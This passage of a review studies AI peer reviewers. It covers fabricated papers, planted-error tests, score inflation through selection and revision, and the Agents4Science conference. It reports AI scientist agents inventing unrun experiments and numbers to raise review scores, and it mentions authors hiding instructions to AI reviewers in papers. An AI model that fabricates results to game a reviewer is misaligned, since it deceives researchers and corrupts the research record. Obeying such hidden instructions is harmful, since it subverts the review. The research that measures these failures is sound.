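### How far the results carry

No human reviewers read the fabricated papers, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better. The workshop reviewers of Sakana AI's paper missed its main faults, which suggests that people might have accepted some of these papers too. In *MLReplicate* (2026), however, people evaluated papers from four AI scientist systems after an automated screening, and they found fabricated or unsupported experimental content in papers from all four systems. One system had left in placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]", which are much easier to notice than a polished table of invented results. A fair comparison would give human and AI reviewers the same mix of fabricated and real papers, with the same amount of information.

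The reviewers also worked under restrictions that a venue could lift. They read each paper once, without searching the literature or questioning the authors. More importantly, they had no research artifacts, so they could not look for the mismatches between paper, code and results that *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts as fabrication. Requesting the code and logs would have been a strong test of these papers, because no experiments had been run and an author would have had to forge both.

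GPT-5 did not see the reviewers' comments, so it could not keep revising a paper to get it accepted. This made the reviewers' task easier than it might be in real life.

Conferences have generally not given AI reviewers the power this panel had. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, in which authors see AI reviews only after replying to the human ones, and the AI plays no part in the decision. The paper argues that venues should test any AI reviewer against attempts to manipulate it before relying on it. *PaperCritic* (2026), which trains a specialised AI reviewer to assess soundness, warns against using its reviews as the only basis for accepting a paper. The results apply more directly to AI scientist systems, many of which use an AI reviewer to decide which of their own papers to keep. *Autonomous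 Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that a biased reviewer's verdict can't be final unless something else verifies it.

Stronger models have also replaced all three reviewers since then, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment directly with 2026 models. A repeat would probably give different numbers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave three leading models the same prompt and found that the shares of planted errors they detected differed by about 50 percentage points. With a gap that large, o3's results are a poor guide to how a current reviewer would do. But Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested a range of automatic reviewers and found that flaws in a paper's logic had no significant effect on their reviews, so reviewers outside this panel share the weakness.

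A repeat would also need a newer model to write the papers. GPT-5 was newer than all three reviewers, which may have given it an advantage. A current reviewer might easily detect GPT-5's fabrications but still struggle to detect those of a model of its own generation.

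## Errors planted in papers to test AI reviewers

The fabricated papers in that experiment were false throughout, so the reviewers had no single mistake to find. Other researchers insert known errors into human-written papers about real research and check whether an AI reviewer's comments mention them. Detection rates in these tests range from about 1% to 81%, depending on the model, its instructions and the kind of error.

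### How a planted-error test works

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* gives a simple example. A paper reports a 2.25× speed-up in both its abstract and its results, and the researcher changes only the abstract, to 2.5×. Suppose a table in the paper shows that the old program took 90 seconds and the new one takes 40. A reader can see that the two figures disagree, and can tell from the table that the abstract is wrong, since 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25.

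The researcher then has to check that a reader could find the error. If the abstract, the results and the table had all been changed to fit 2.5×, the paper would be consistent, and a reviewer could not fairly be blamed for missing the change. Language models usually propose the errors, and some of their changes are not errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 unclear. A reviewer that correctly said nothing about the invalid ones would be scored as having missed them.

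The AI reviewer reads the altered paper, and another language model usually decides whether any of the reviewer's comments match the error. A comment that "the abstract claims 2.5× but the results give 2.25×" is clearly a match. A request for "stronger evidence of the speed-up" is harder to judge, because it concerns the right claim but does not say what is wrong. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* would count that request as a miss, since it requires a comment to say both where the error is and what it is.

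*FLAWS* has a looser rule. Its models return passages that they suspect of containing an error, and a passage counts as a match if it is similar enough to the text affected by the planted error:

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) ÷ (words in the longer passage)

The threshold is 0.5, so a model that returns a 12-word sentence with two words wrong scores 0.83 and gets credit. A language model also judges the passages, and passing either test counts as a match. A model could therefore get credit for returning the abstract's sentence about the speed-up even if it misunderstood the problem.

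### Errors missed in ordinary reviews

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 ICLR 2026 submissions containing 145 planted errors. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. This rose to 22.2% when they were told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the descriptions of figures against the figures.

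The models did best on errors they could spot within one sentence, such as a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05. In ordinary reviews, Pixtral found about two thirds of these statistical errors, and Qwen found between a sixth and about a quarter. Qwen found at most 3% of changed numbers like the one in the speed-up example. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the tables show it rising.

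These models might not have changed their verdicts even if they had found an error. Human reviewers had clearly rejected a set of unaltered papers, scoring them 3.4 out of 10 on average, but both models gave those papers average scores of at least 7.

Dycke and Gurevych found that flawed logic had no significant effect on AI reviews. They altered the reasoning in nearly 150 full papers and compared reviews of the altered and original versions, without matching comments to errors. Any consistent difference between the two sets of reviews would have had to come from the planted errors.

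In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used 115 papers from the same dataset for a more direct test, checking whether the review listed the error as a weakness. They trained a small model to log the claims it still needed to verify and to use that log to choose which part of the paper to read next. This model's reviews listed 27% of the errors. Sakana's Automated Reviewer, in the version released with AI Scientist v2, listed 21% when they ran it on Qwen3.5, a much larger model.

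These percentages amount to about 31 and 24 papers, a gap that could easily be chance. Each reviewer found 27% of the altered conclusions, and most of the difference came from a category called findings, where ProReviewer caught 24% and the Automated Reviewer 9%. ProReviewer also sometimes recorded an error in its log but left it out of the review. Some misses in other tests may also be errors that the model detected but did not report.

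Sakana AI's own researchers have also tested the Automated Reviewer. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers. They first used a language model to map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on each other, so that they could compare contradictions of a main claim with contradictions of minor details. Each reviewing system wrote several reviews of a paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any of those reviews identified it.

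Their new system, which reads a paper three times before writing a review, found more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems. One of those three was the Automated Reviewer, which must therefore have missed roughly four in five of these contradictions, or more. It ran on an older OpenAI model in this test, so the result may not apply to the o4-mini version.

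### Better results from newer models

*FLAWS* asked five models to list up to ten passages containing errors, with the most serious first. Across 713 altered papers from ICML 2025, GPT-5 found the planted error most often, in 39.1% of papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro least often, in 19.8%.

To make these papers difficult, the researchers had the model that planted each error try to find it, and they discarded every error it found. Together with other filters, this removed 93% of the errors GPT-5 had written. The 39.1% score is therefore for unusually hard errors, and GPT-5 would probably find a larger share of unfiltered ones.

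Nguyen and colleagues got a much higher figure on 24 papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best result came from OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, which found 71.6% of the errors. OpenAIReview comes from the University of Chicago, where most of the team works, not from OpenAI. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so it can notice when a later section contradicts an earlier one. With a single prompt and no OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors.

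In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, again GPT-5.5, found 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found 30. Litvak describes the 71.6% from Nguyen and colleagues as very similar to his own result, but he had discarded his first set of errors when the models found them too easily. Keeping that set would have given a higher figure, so the similarity doesn't mean that AI reviewers find about 71% of errors in general.

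The highest detection rate, 81.1%, comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which tested twelve systems on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers containing 357 planted errors. GPT-5.5 reached that rate on the machine-learning papers when given detailed instructions. Two smaller open reviewers found less than 3% of the errors in either field. One of them had learned to write like a human reviewer from about 79,000 conference reviews, but that training had evidently not taught it to find errors.

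| Study | Papers | What the reviewer produced | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 55 | Scored review | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to cross-check |
| Fang and colleagues | 115 | Review | 2% to 27% |
| Teo and colleagues | 257 | Several reviews | Over 70% of contradictions of main claims for the best system |
| *FLAWS* | 713 altered copies | Up to ten suspect passages | 19.8% to 39.1% |
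| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 | List of comments | 12.3% to 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10 | List of findings | 30% to 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 30 | Referee report | 1.1% to 81.1% |

### Why the results differ so much

The choice of model has the largest effect on how many errors are found. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap and fast model, found 14.7% of the errors, while GPT-5.5 found 59.8% with the same single prompt. The 12.1% in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* comes from two much older models, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

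Instructions matter too, especially for weaker models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line prompt that explained how to check a paper's mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
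| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.5 found most of the errors even when the prompt asked only for an ordinary report, so a model can now catch them in a general review. But Gemini's detection rate more than tripled with the detailed prompt.

The detailed prompt also changed how Claude Code used its tools. With the short prompt, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any code. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 longer programs to check calculations, and its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%. Giving a reviewer tools may therefore achieve little unless it is also told to use them.

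These gains may be somewhat larger than a reviewer would get in practice. The detailed prompt covered the same four areas as the planted errors, and the cross-checking instruction in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* listed some of the same mismatches planted in that study. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a paper can't tailor the prompt this closely.

The share of errors found also depends on the kind of error, but the hardest kinds to find differ between studies. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis, but only 47% of small changes to equations, such as a reversed sign. A reviewer may have to work through the equation to notice this. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 91% of the mathematical errors in the machine-learning papers. False statements about cited papers were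 harder to find in that study, because checking them can require reading the cited paper.

Teo and colleagues show how much the rule for matching reviews to known errors can change the measured detection rate. They gave their system papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, and compared its reviews with the authors' explanations. The system found 16% of the errors when the review had to match the explanation exactly, and 26% when it only had to raise a similar problem. Under the strict rule, one review counted as a miss even though it questioned the proof of "Lemma 9", and a flaw in that lemma was the author's reason for withdrawing the paper.

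A reviewer can also find more errors by making more comments. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5's first suggestion was correct for 9.0% of the papers, and at least one of its first ten was correct for 39.1%. Reviewer3 found only 26.5% of the errors in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, who point out that Reviewer3 is designed to return a few high-priority comments. A short review may well be more useful to an author than a long one, even though it finds fewer of the planted errors.

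### Pooling different models

The earlier panel of AI reviewers averaged its scores, which gives little weight to a fault that only one model notices. Pooling the reviews instead keeps every problem that any model reports. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, while the best single model found 71.6%. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93.

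The six models in OpenAIReview still miss many of the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have found more than 99%. Instead, they all missed 16.7%, which shows that some errors are hard for all of them. Adding more models of the same kind would probably bring diminishing gains.

It is less clear whether running one model repeatedly helps. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found that the repeats caught no additional errors. In *FLAWS*, however, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had written, after missing all of them during the filtering. Some of this improvement may not come from repetition, because GPT-5 worked from the paper's source file the first time and a PDF the second time, and the second test had the looser matching rule.

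Pooling also produces more comments than a human editor could check on every submission. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. An AI scientist system could try to act on all of them, but it would need a way to decide which were correct.

### Errors of omission

Litvak created some of his errors by deleting text instead of changing it. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required, and in another he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. All seven errors that no system found were omissions.

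One of the seven involved two statements about how the researchers conducted their study. The first concerned preregistration, which means publicly recording a plan before collecting the data. The second said that the paper reported every measure, experimental condition and data exclusion. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did.

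A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but it has to know what the paper should contain to notice an omission. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when they had both the original and edited documents.

This weakness is particularly relevant to AI scientist systems, which may run an experiment five times and report only the best result. A checklist could prompt the reviewer to ask whether the paper reports every run. But the system could falsely state in the paper that all runs are reported, and the reviewer would need the logs to check.

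### False alarms

Most of these studies don't measure false alarms, which are comments that report an error where there is none. This is a serious gap because a reviewer can raise its detection rate by questioning almost everything. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors. If each error accounted for one comment, that leaves 441 others, or about 44 per paper. These may be real faults in the original papers, trivial complaints or false alarms, and Litvak did not check which.

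Making more comments did not always help, either. With its extra reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and found only 66 errors.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measures false alarms by having each system also review unaltered copies of the 30 papers. Language models and automatic calculations then checked the errors each system reported. Excluding the two small open reviewers, fewer than 9% of each system's reported errors on the astrophysics papers were judged clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, the rate was between 11.5% and 22.7% for three models with the detailed prompt and below 10% for the other systems.

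These are percentages of reported errors, not of papers, so they depend on how many errors the reviewer reports in total. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 reported 131 errors in the unaltered machine-learning papers, of which 12 were clearly false. With the detailed prompt, it reported 69 errors, of which 9 were clearly false. The percentage that were clearly false rose from 9% to 13%, even though the number fell.

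The real number of false alarms is probably higher than the nine found across 15 papers. The check covered only clear claims that something was wrong, not comments that were open to interpretation, and the percentages leave out cases the checkers found ambiguous. Language models also made many of the judgements. Claims of mathematical errors were the least reliable, with 30% clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems.

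Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 for ordinary use and let users vote on its comments, which received 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A language model classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms and another 63 as correct points that the author had apparently dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes can't show how often the system was wrong overall.

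### Whether planted errors resemble those of AI scientist systems

A planted error usually contradicts something else in the paper, because the rest of the paper still describes the original research. A bug in an AI scientist system's code may leave no such contradiction, as in the bird-song example. High scores in these tests therefore don't show that a reviewer would catch faulty code or invented data.

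Some errors in AI-written papers resemble planted ones. The first AI Scientist described a worse result as an improvement, and its successor's workshop paper said that attention made little difference when a figure showed a large one. The second error is worrying because a reviewer has to check the figure to catch it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* tested two models on planted errors, including nine that only a figure could reveal, and neither model reliably checked those nine against the figure. When given figures, the models detected a smaller share of errors overall and scored the papers higher.

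AI-written papers may also contain several visible faults, which gives a reviewer more chances to find one. If a reviewer had a 27% chance of finding each error, as ProReviewer did, and a paper had five unrelated errors, the reviewer would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.73⁵). But a reviewer that reads carelessly or lacks the relevant knowledge may miss all five.

The errors in the withdrawn papers occurred naturally, which makes them a useful comparison. Under the strict matching rule, Sakana's Automated Reviewer found 9% of them, and the new system by Teo and colleagues found 16%, far below its results on planted contradictions. The planted errors may have been easier to find partly because they read unnaturally. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit well with the surrounding sentences. However, the change of field could also explain much of the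 drop, because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and the reviewers were designed for machine learning.

None of these studies tested AI reviewers on errors that AI scientist systems made in their own papers. Researchers could do so by having experts audit such papers and their code, as Yamada and colleagues did for the workshop paper, and recording which errors a reader could have found in the text. This would be slow, but it would test reviewers on the errors that matter for these systems instead of those easiest to plant.

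### Whether people would do better

People might also miss many of these errors. *FLAWS* cites earlier controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. Dycke and other colleagues have also altered papers to study how human reviewers reason. But the seven studies in the table report no detection rate for human reviewers on the same altered papers, so a score of 71% could be better or worse than an expert's.

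A test of human reviewers would also have to specify how much time they get, since a reviewer with an afternoon might check the main claims and skip the arithmetic. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents, so an editor could afford to run it on every submission if someone had time to check what it reported, even if a careful expert would find more errors.

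## Papers selected or revised to raise AI review scores

Developers of AI scientist systems often use AI reviews to decide which papers to keep or revise. They keep the highest-scoring of several papers, or have the system revise a paper until its score goes up. Either practice can produce better papers, but it can also produce papers that score higher without being better. In a planted-error test, by contrast, the paper stays the same whatever the AI reviewer writes.

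### A simulation with AI authors and AI reviewers

In *LLM-REval*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference that received both human-written and AI-written papers. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and gave each one's keywords to an AI research agent, which wrote a paper on the same subject. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea and planned experiments. It then predicted the results because running the experiments would have taken too long.

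The model DeepSeek-R1 reviewed all the papers, playing three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the area chair. Each reviewer scored the paper before and after the reply, and the area chair gave a seventh score. A paper was accepted if the seven scores averaged at least 6 out of 10.

| | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Share accepted | 49% | 78% |
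| Share scoring higher than the paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The averages differ by only 0.28 points, but the threshold falls between them, so the gap has a large effect on acceptance.

Li and colleagues' simulation, presented as a study of bias, also shows how an AI reviewer treats fabricated results. The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers, although nobody had run the experiments in any of them. That is close to the highest acceptance rate in the *BadScientist* experiment, even though the simulation's research agent was not told to deceive anyone.

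### Whether people agreed with the scores

To check the scores, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs with the widest gaps, in which the AI-written papers scored about 0.8 points higher on average. They recruited 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of whom also co-authored the study. Two people compared each pair without knowing which paper an AI had written. To avoid giving this away, the researchers removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers.

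In 30 comparisons, people preferred the human-written paper 17 times (56.7%) and the AI-written one 10 times (33.3%), with three ties. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that people prefer human-written papers. It does suggest that they don't share the AI reviewer's strong preference for AI-written ones.

Choosing pairs with very wide score gaps weakens even this conclusion. Such gaps are partly due to luck, because the reviewer's random errors happened to favour one paper, so people would tend to disagree with the most extreme scores even if the reviewer had no general bias. A random sample of pairs would have avoided this problem.

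### Style or quality

The AI-written papers may have scored higher because of their style or because they were better papers. Li and colleagues favour the first explanation. They had a language model reword human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This gain is almost as large as the score gap between human-written and AI-written papers, so style could account for most of it.

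The AI-written papers came from models made by the reviewer's own developer. GPT-4o and a small Gemini model also gave these papers higher average scores on three of the ten topics, so the reviewer was not simply favouring text from its developer's models.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, isolated one feature of style, how confident a paper sounds. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, telling it to keep the evidence and the scope of every claim the same. A confident version of the bird-song paper might say that the model "clearly outperforms" the older method, while a cautious one might say that it "appears to outperform" the older method.

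All six AI reviewers in the study scored the confident version of a paper above the cautious one more often than the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored the confident version higher for 20% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 8%, and gave both the same score for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% and the cautious version higher for 6%, and it accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version. The same model wrote both versions, so a preference for AI-written text can't explain the difference.

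The reviewers penalized caution more than they rewarded confidence. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words or phrases per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. The lower scores are arguably reasonable, because heavy hedging suggests weak evidence, but they create an unfortunate incentive for AI scientist systems, whose results often deserve caution.

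In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) show how differences in quality can look like favouritism. They analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from real conferences and estimated from word frequencies which texts an AI had helped write. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. AI-assisted reviewers therefore seemed to favour AI-assisted papers by an extra 0.38 points.

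Most of the extra score that AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. The difference fell to about 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. When GPT-4o wrote reviews on its own, it gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality.

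Leniency towards weak papers can't fully explain the scores in the simulation, however, because it would narrow the gap between weak and strong papers without putting the weak ones ahead. The AI-written papers must have had another advantage, which may not have been only style. An agent that predicts its results can report that its method worked, while human researchers have to report what happened. The rewording test is better evidence of a style preference than the comparison between AI-written and human-written papers, because it keeps a paper's results fixed.

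### Keeping the best-scored paper

Suppose an AI scientist system writes ten papers and its developer keeps the one with the highest AI review score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. How good the paper really is depends on the correlation *r* between score and quality. If the two are jointly normal, then, measuring both in standard deviations from the mean,

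expected quality = *r* × expected score

The expected quality is 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean if *r* = 0.3, and 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 if *r* = 0.7.

| | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, best of 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Expected quality, best of 10 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Chance that the chosen paper is worse than average | 32% | 9% |
| Expected quality, best of 100 | 0.75 | 1.76 |

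If the ten papers deserve 4 out of 10 on average, and scores and quality both have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one will score about 5.5. It will deserve about 4.5 if the correlation between score and quality is 0.3, and about 5.1 if it is 0.7. Selection improves quality in both cases, but by less than the 1.5-point rise in score.

Generating more papers does little to make up for an inaccurate reviewer. If review scores have a correlation of 0.3 with paper quality, the top-scoring paper out of 100 is still worse on average than the top-scoring paper out of ten when the correlation is 0.7. The developer would need more than 3,000 papers at 0.3 to match it.

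Real AI reviewers may fall anywhere in this range. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, compared AI and human scores on 984 submissions to language-technology conferences. Averaged over several prompts, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.28 for six models. The best combination of model and prompt reached 0.385. But human scores are also a noisy measure of quality. Two human reviews of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.264. If their errors are independent, each has a correlation of √0.264, or about 0.51, with the quality both reviewers are trying to judge, so even an AI score that measured this quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.51 with a human score.

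Dividing the AI correlations by 0.51 gives rough estimates of how strongly the AI scores correlate with quality. The estimates are between 0.34 and 0.55 for the six models and 0.75 for the best combination. They are probably too high, because Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with whichever human score was closest to it. "Quality" here means what human reviewers agree on, which may not include whether the code works.

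Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between their AI reviewer's scores and human scores on papers that ICLR reviewers had scored either clearly low or clearly high. The correlation is probably lower among papers from a single AI scientist system, because those papers are likely to be more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Selecting papers by score can also favour those with false claims. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. It wrote six papers from each of three starting papers. One of the researchers read each set, checked the code and results, and picked the best paper. In one set, the chosen paper had an AI review score of 6, while others had scored 6.25 and 6.50. The higher-scoring papers contained more invented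 numbers and claims, so a developer who relied on the scores would have kept a worse paper.

Sakana's AI Scientist also uses a model's judgement to select experiments, so this kind of error can occur before there is a paper to review.

### Revising a paper to satisfy the reviewer

Unlike selection, revision changes the paper in response to the reviewer's comments. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the research agent revised the 22 AI-written papers that the reviewer had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reviews that guided the changes, and three other models also scored the papers before and after revision.

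| Reviewer | Before revision | After revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

The gain was largest in the scores from DeepSeek, the model that had guided the revision, as expected if the agent was partly catering to that model's preferences. But some of DeepSeek's gain probably did not come from the revision. The agent revised only papers that DeepSeek had scored below 6. Some of these had scored low by chance, so a second review would on average have raised their scores even without changes. The other models' scores were not used to select the papers, so the average gain of about 0.10 in those scores is a better estimate of the improvement.

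The average score DeepSeek gave to 35 rejected human-written papers also rose, from 5.66 to 6.02, after an AI revision. All the AI-written papers were accepted after at most two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers were still below the acceptance threshold after five. ICLR's reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted one of them. Li and colleagues noticed that low-scoring human-written papers were often about risks, bias or other limitations of AI, and suspect that the AI reviewer marks down critical work.

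*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that a single rewrite by a model raised the AI review scores of 60 ICLR 2026 papers by 0.45 points on average. The model received each paper along with an AI review of it. The paper attributes the gain to changes in style, but Hatzel and colleagues point out that the instructions did not limit the model to cosmetic edits. In their own experiment, one model reviewed and edited papers for ten rounds. In some settings this raised the overall scores of 36% of the papers, so revising for a reviewer often fails even when the same model does both jobs. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, a practice most conferences forbid.

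### Results added without experiments

An AI scientist system can invent evidence when a reviewer asks for more. Miyai and colleagues built a system that sends its drafts to AI reviewers taken from both versions of Sakana's AI Scientist, and a writing agent revises the text in response. When a reviewer asked for more thorough ablation studies, the agent often added studies that nobody had run, and the review score then went up.

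The reviewer saw only the paper, so the authors appeared to have done what it asked. Its criticism was reasonable but made the paper less truthful, just as the writing prompt had led the first AI Scientist to invent ablation studies.

Miyai and colleagues tried to stop the agent from inventing data or results when a reviewer asked for something it didn't have. They told it not to, and they gave it a clearly organised summary of the actual experiments. The summary was particularly important, because without enough information about the real results, the agent still tended to invent some despite the instruction.

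The remedies reduced the problem but did not end it. The researchers compared three finished papers with the code and results and found that two described extra experiments that were never run. The invented material was in the supporting analyses, where a reader would be less likely to notice it than in the main results.

### Telling improvement from score inflation

AI reviews can also lead to real improvements. Li and colleagues examined 117 criticisms that the AI reviewer made of the original AI-written papers but did not repeat after the revision. Two co-authors compared the relevant passages and agreed that 81 had improved. The study reports this as 47% of the 174 criticisms that changes to the text could have resolved, but its own counts add up to 194, which would make it 42%. Since the agent had run no experiments, these improvements made the papers clearer or more complete but could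 not make their results more reliable.

Human experts could test whether revision improved the papers by scoring the original and revised versions without knowing which was which. Scores from a different AI reviewer are weaker evidence, because AI reviewers share some preferences. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Researchers should also have the reviewer rescore some unrevised papers, to measure how much scores rise without any changes, and score some papers after a purely stylistic rewrite.

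None of this would reveal whether a newly added result is real. In the bird-song example, the AI reviewer asked for a test with wind and traffic noise. The system could run that test, say in the paper that it had not, or add a table of invented accuracies. The invented table might well earn the highest score, since the system can choose any numbers. To catch this, someone has to check that each result added during revision matches a new run in the logs. Even if the system did run the noise test, the program would still have been trained on the recordings used to test it. The revised paper could therefore get a higher score while its main result remained worthless.

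## Venues where AI systems are both authors and reviewers

At some venues, AI reviewers help decide which AI-written papers get published. The best-documented case is Agents4Science, a one-day online conference that researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held on 22 October 2025. The organizers describe it in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* as the first venue to require AI authorship.

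### How Agents4Science chose its papers

The rules in Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities* required an AI system to be the main author and do the coding, figures and writing. People could offer ideas, check the output and give feedback, and they had to state how much of each stage the AI had done.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the conference organisers' own account. Agents4Science received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete and sent the other 253 to three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three had the same instructions, which the organisers refined on past ICLR papers to bring the AI scores closer to human ones. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 out of 6, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered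 both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, 19% of the 253.

Authors could not reply to the reviews or submit a revision, so they could not rework a paper to please the AI reviewers. The organisers expected some errors to get through and published the papers and reviews so that others could look for mistakes.

Authors estimated that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved more human help. The percentages imply that the conference accepted about 7 of the 59 almost fully AI-made papers (12%) and 41 of the other 194 (21%), a difference that could be due to chance.

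### How the AI scores compared with human scores

| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The three models agreed moderately about which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs, but Gemini gave much higher scores. A paper that got 3 from GPT-5, 3 from Claude and 6 from Gemini would have averaged 4.0 and gone to an expert, even though GPT-5 and Claude had both scored it below the threshold.

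Gemini's average distance from the experts, 2.73 points, is very large for a six-point scale. If Gemini scored all 79 papers at least as high as the expert did, the experts' average was at most 6 − 2.73 = 3.27, well below the 4.0 that the papers needed from the AI reviewers.

A blog post, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, reaches a similar conclusion from an AI-assisted analysis of the public reviews. On papers with both AI and expert reviews, the AI scores were about one point higher on average. Some of that gap arises because experts read only papers with high AI scores, and some of those scores were high by luck. But luck can't explain why Gemini's scores were three times as far from the experts' scores as GPT-5's were on the same papers.

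The post is also only partly right that the generous model outweighs the other two when their scores are averaged. A model that adds two points to every paper leaves their order unchanged, so the effect is the same as lowering the threshold. A more practical problem is that the AI reviewers rated their own confidence 5 out of 5 in all 751 reviews in the post's data, so an organiser could not use these ratings to identify doubtful reviews.

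After reading the experts' reviews, the organisers rejected 31 (39%) of the 79 papers that the AI reviewers had accepted. Some of those 31 may have been sound but uninteresting. The experts did not read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers had rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good.

### Errors in the submissions

As in the planted-error tests, the AI reviewers could catch contradictions within a paper. All three noticed that one abstract did not match the rest of the paper, which also named two different genes as its best predictor of patients' outcomes. In another paper, a reviewer noticed that R² was given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

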